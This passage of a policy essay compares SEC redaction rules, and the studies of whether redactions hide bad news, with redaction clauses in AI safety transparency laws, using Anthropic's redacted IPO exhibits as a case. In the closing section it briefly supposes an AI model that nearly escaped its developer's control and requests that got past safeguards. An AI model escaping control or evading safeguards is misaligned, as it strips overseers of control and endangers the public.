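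Researchers usually can't read the redacted text, so they study its effects on share prices and trading. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, studied redactions that the SEC had approved under the older route. They expected investors who suspected that others knew more to demand a wider gap between buying and selling prices, offer to trade fewer shares at those prices, and trade less overall. Their results broadly supported this. But investors would be cautious about hidden good news too, so the study doesn't show that companies were hiding problems.

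Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016) found that almost 40 percent of companies going public redacted something from their registration filings. Shares in the companies that redacted tended to rise more on the first day of trading, which means the companies had sold them for less than they might have. Investors seem to have wanted a discount for the missing information. The companies presumably got something in return for accepting a lower price, plausibly protection from competitors.

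The strongest evidence that some companies hide bad news comes from a study by Bao, Kim and Su, which they summarize in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). To measure bad news that managers knew about and the public didn't, they looked at short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. Short sellers research companies closely, and earlier studies had found that much of what they know overlaps with what managers know. The researchers estimated how much short selling a company's ordinary characteristics would predict, and treated any short selling beyond that as a sign of hidden bad news.

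Companies with more of this unexplained short selling were more likely to ask the SEC for confidential treatment. The link was stronger where executives received more of their pay in shares, where outsiders monitored the company less, and where the company faced less risk of a lawsuit. Among the companies that asked, those with more unexplained short selling later performed worse and were more likely to suffer a sudden fall in their share price.

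This pattern fits concealment well but doesn't prove it. Short sellers might target a company because its redactions make them suspicious, for example, or a company in trouble might have more reason to protect itself from rivals. The later poor performance suggests that the short sellers were often right about the company, but it doesn't show that the bad news was in the redacted lines.

Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders' share sales were more profitable over the next six months when made after the company filed a redacted contract. This was especially true for research and licensing contracts, and for companies with trade secrets or hidden bad news. Insiders didn't seem to exploit the redacted information in the same way when they bought shares, and their purchases looked more like a signal of confidence in the company.

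Taken together, the studies suggest that companies redact both to protect good products and to hide failing contracts.

### Did lighter review lead to more redaction?

*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) compares companies before and after the 2019 change. The earlier test required redacted information to be immaterial to investors but harmful if competitors saw it. The paper begins with the tension between these requirements, because a number that could reduce a company's sales if disclosed would often affect the value of its shares too.

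Their main sample covered filings from January 2007 to April 2019, according to *Redacted* (2023), an article from Southern Methodist University, where Yoon worked. For each filing, they measured how quickly the share price adjusted to new information over 253 trading days, about a year, and looked at insiders' trades around the filing date. After a company filed a redacted contract, its share price adjusted significantly more slowly and insiders traded significantly more than after an unredacted filing. At least some of the text companies called immaterial therefore seems to have mattered to investors, even while the SEC was reviewing every application.

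After the 2019 change, companies redacted more often and the increase in insider trading became larger, but prices adjusted no more slowly than before. The researchers concluded that reducing the SEC's oversight might not be in investors' interests.

Some increase was likely even if every company stayed honest. Under the older route, a company had to pay lawyers to prepare an application, so it may not have bothered to protect a minor secret. Removing that cost would lead to more legitimate redactions as well as more abuse. The pandemic also disrupted markets within a year of the change, so comparisons of trading before and after the change are less reliable. The increases appear smaller in larger samples, and dropping the competitive-harm test doesn't seem to have made redactions more common.

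The change probably made redaction somewhat more common, but there is no good evidence of widespread improper redaction. The staff's power to ask for the full text may have helped to prevent it. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that companies that redacted contracts received more comment letters from the SEC and took longer to resolve them, especially when the letters concerned confidential business information. The researchers can't rule out that complicated companies both redact more and attract more letters for other reasons.

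The SEC may change the rule again. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked for public comments by April on how to revise the whole regulation so that companies have to disclose only material information.

### Anthropic's redacted contracts

Anthropic filed its first registration statement on 26 October 2026, ten days before METR published its redacted assessment of the company's research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, read the 33 exhibits and found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements. The missing items include:

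- the price of each "chip pod", a unit of computing hardware;
- the revenue targets that affect Google's funding;
- the amounts of computing capacity that affect Amazon's funding;
- several of the prices at which investments convert into shares.

Anthropic marks each redaction with "[\*\*\*]" and cites Item 601(b)(10)(iv) as its authority. It doesn't give a separate reason for each redaction, and the SEC's rule doesn't require one.

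The public can still learn a lot from the unredacted terms. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (a form of debt) instead of cash for the chip rent Anthropic owes it. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. An investor can use these terms to estimate how quickly the debt could grow without knowing the price of a chip pod.

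Redacting the revenue targets is more questionable. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on them, so an investor might reasonably want to know whether Anthropic has nearly reached them or would have to double its sales. By redacting them, Anthropic is asserting that they aren't material. It could argue that the prospectus describes the funding well enough, or that it could raise the money elsewhere. The SEC's staff can test that argument by asking for the targets. Outsiders may not know for some time whether the staff has asked, because the SEC normally publishes its letters about a registration only after the review ends.

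Anthropic filed its financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google under Exhibit 4, the category for documents that set out investors' rights, but the rule it cites covers material contracts, which belong under Exhibit 10. The mismatch probably makes no difference, because agreements of this size are material contracts wherever the company lists them.

Even if SEC staff accept all the redactions, the agency will not have endorsed them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard warning that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate and adequate.

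### The SEC's rules beside the AI laws

California and New York share a column because their redaction clauses are almost identical.

| | SEC, older route | SEC, since 2019 | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality limit | No redaction of material information | No redaction of material information | None | None, but a Model Report summary must describe results and safeguards |
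| Marking | A mark at each gap | A notice on the first page, an entry in the exhibit list and brackets at each gap | An explanation in the document, but not clearly a mark at each gap | None |
| Reasons given to the public | None | A standard statement that the text is immaterial and private | The kind of text removed and why, as far as safety and secrecy allow | None |
| Officials' access to the full text | With every application | On request, with the company's reasons | Probably only by subpoena | Routine for signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports |
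| Expiry | On the date in the order, unless the SEC extends it | None | None | None |

An article from Troutman in the *Wake Forest Law Review Online* describes secrecy under the newer SEC procedure as indefinite, so the 2019 change removed the end date for secrecy as well as the requirement to apply for it. In that respect, the SEC has moved closer to the states.

The states require a developer to tell readers what kind of information it removed, while the SEC lets a company filing a contract use the same standard notice every time. Readers can often tell from the rest of a contract what is missing, so the difference is smaller in practice. In the battery clause, for example, the gaps are clearly a price and a failure rate. If a developer removed two whole paragraphs from a safety report without describing them, readers might have no idea what they were about.

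The SEC's staff can check a doubtful redaction more easily than the two states' attorneys general can. They can ask for one contract and the reasons for redacting it, without opening an investigation or suspecting fraud. New York's DFS office might be able to create a similar procedure for frameworks.

The materiality limit would make the biggest difference. If METR's November assessment had been subject to a rule like the SEC's, but one that barred redacting information "important to understanding the risk" instead of information "material to investors", many of Anthropic's redactions would have been very hard to justify.

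### Where the analogy fails

A materiality limit suits contracts because their most important terms are rarely dangerous to publish. If the battery maker has to reveal that its customer can cancel at a 5 percent failure rate, it may lose money, but nobody gets hurt. But the most important detail about an AI model may also be the most dangerous. The best evidence that a model can help someone make a biological weapon might be the instructions it wrote, and the best evidence that a safeguard doesn't work might be the request that got past it. A law that required developers to publish everything important would make them publish those instructions and requests.

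Lawmakers could deal with this by applying the limit only to commercial secrets, roughly as Hattingh proposes. A developer would still have an incentive to describe a commercial secret as a safety risk, so someone outside the company would need to read the passage.

Investors and the public also need different information. If a model almost escaped its developer's control, the incident might cost the company nothing and leave its share price unchanged. The SEC would then have little reason to object if the company redacted the incident from a contract with a security firm, but people who might be harmed next time would care a great deal. The price Anthropic pays for chips could affect its profits for years, but it wouldn't show the public whether its models are safe.

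Investors can protect themselves against hidden risks better than the public can. An investor who thinks a company is hiding too much can refuse to buy its shares or demand a lower price, as buyers of newly listed companies seem to do. Investors can also sue if a registration statement leaves out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If an AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down a hospital, people living nearby can't opt out of that risk, and they can't sue under New York's AI act if a developer hid it.

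Contract secrets also usually lose their sensitivity faster than safety secrets. A chip price matters less once both companies have negotiated a new one, so an order with an end date made sense. Confidentiality for a description of an unfixed security flaw could also end on a set date, because the description should become harmless after the developer fixes the flaw. But instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. An expiry rule for safety documents would have to treat these cases differently.

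The SEC also starts with a document that the company didn't write for the public. The battery maker and the carmaker negotiated their contract to govern a transaction, so it had to be precise enough for both to rely on. The company can redact a term, but it can't replace the contract with a vaguer one for its filing. A developer writes its transparency report for the public, so it can leave details out from the beginning. Filed contracts can omit details too, since lenders often put some of their fees in a separate letter that the borrower doesn't file.

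Researchers can test whether the SEC's system works because companies file their contracts in one public database and mark where they removed text. Later share prices then give some indication of whether the missing text mattered. Nobody collects AI safety documents in the same way, and safety has no equivalent of a share price. If a developer redacts a warning sign and no disaster follows, the warning might have been unimportant, or the developer might have been lucky.
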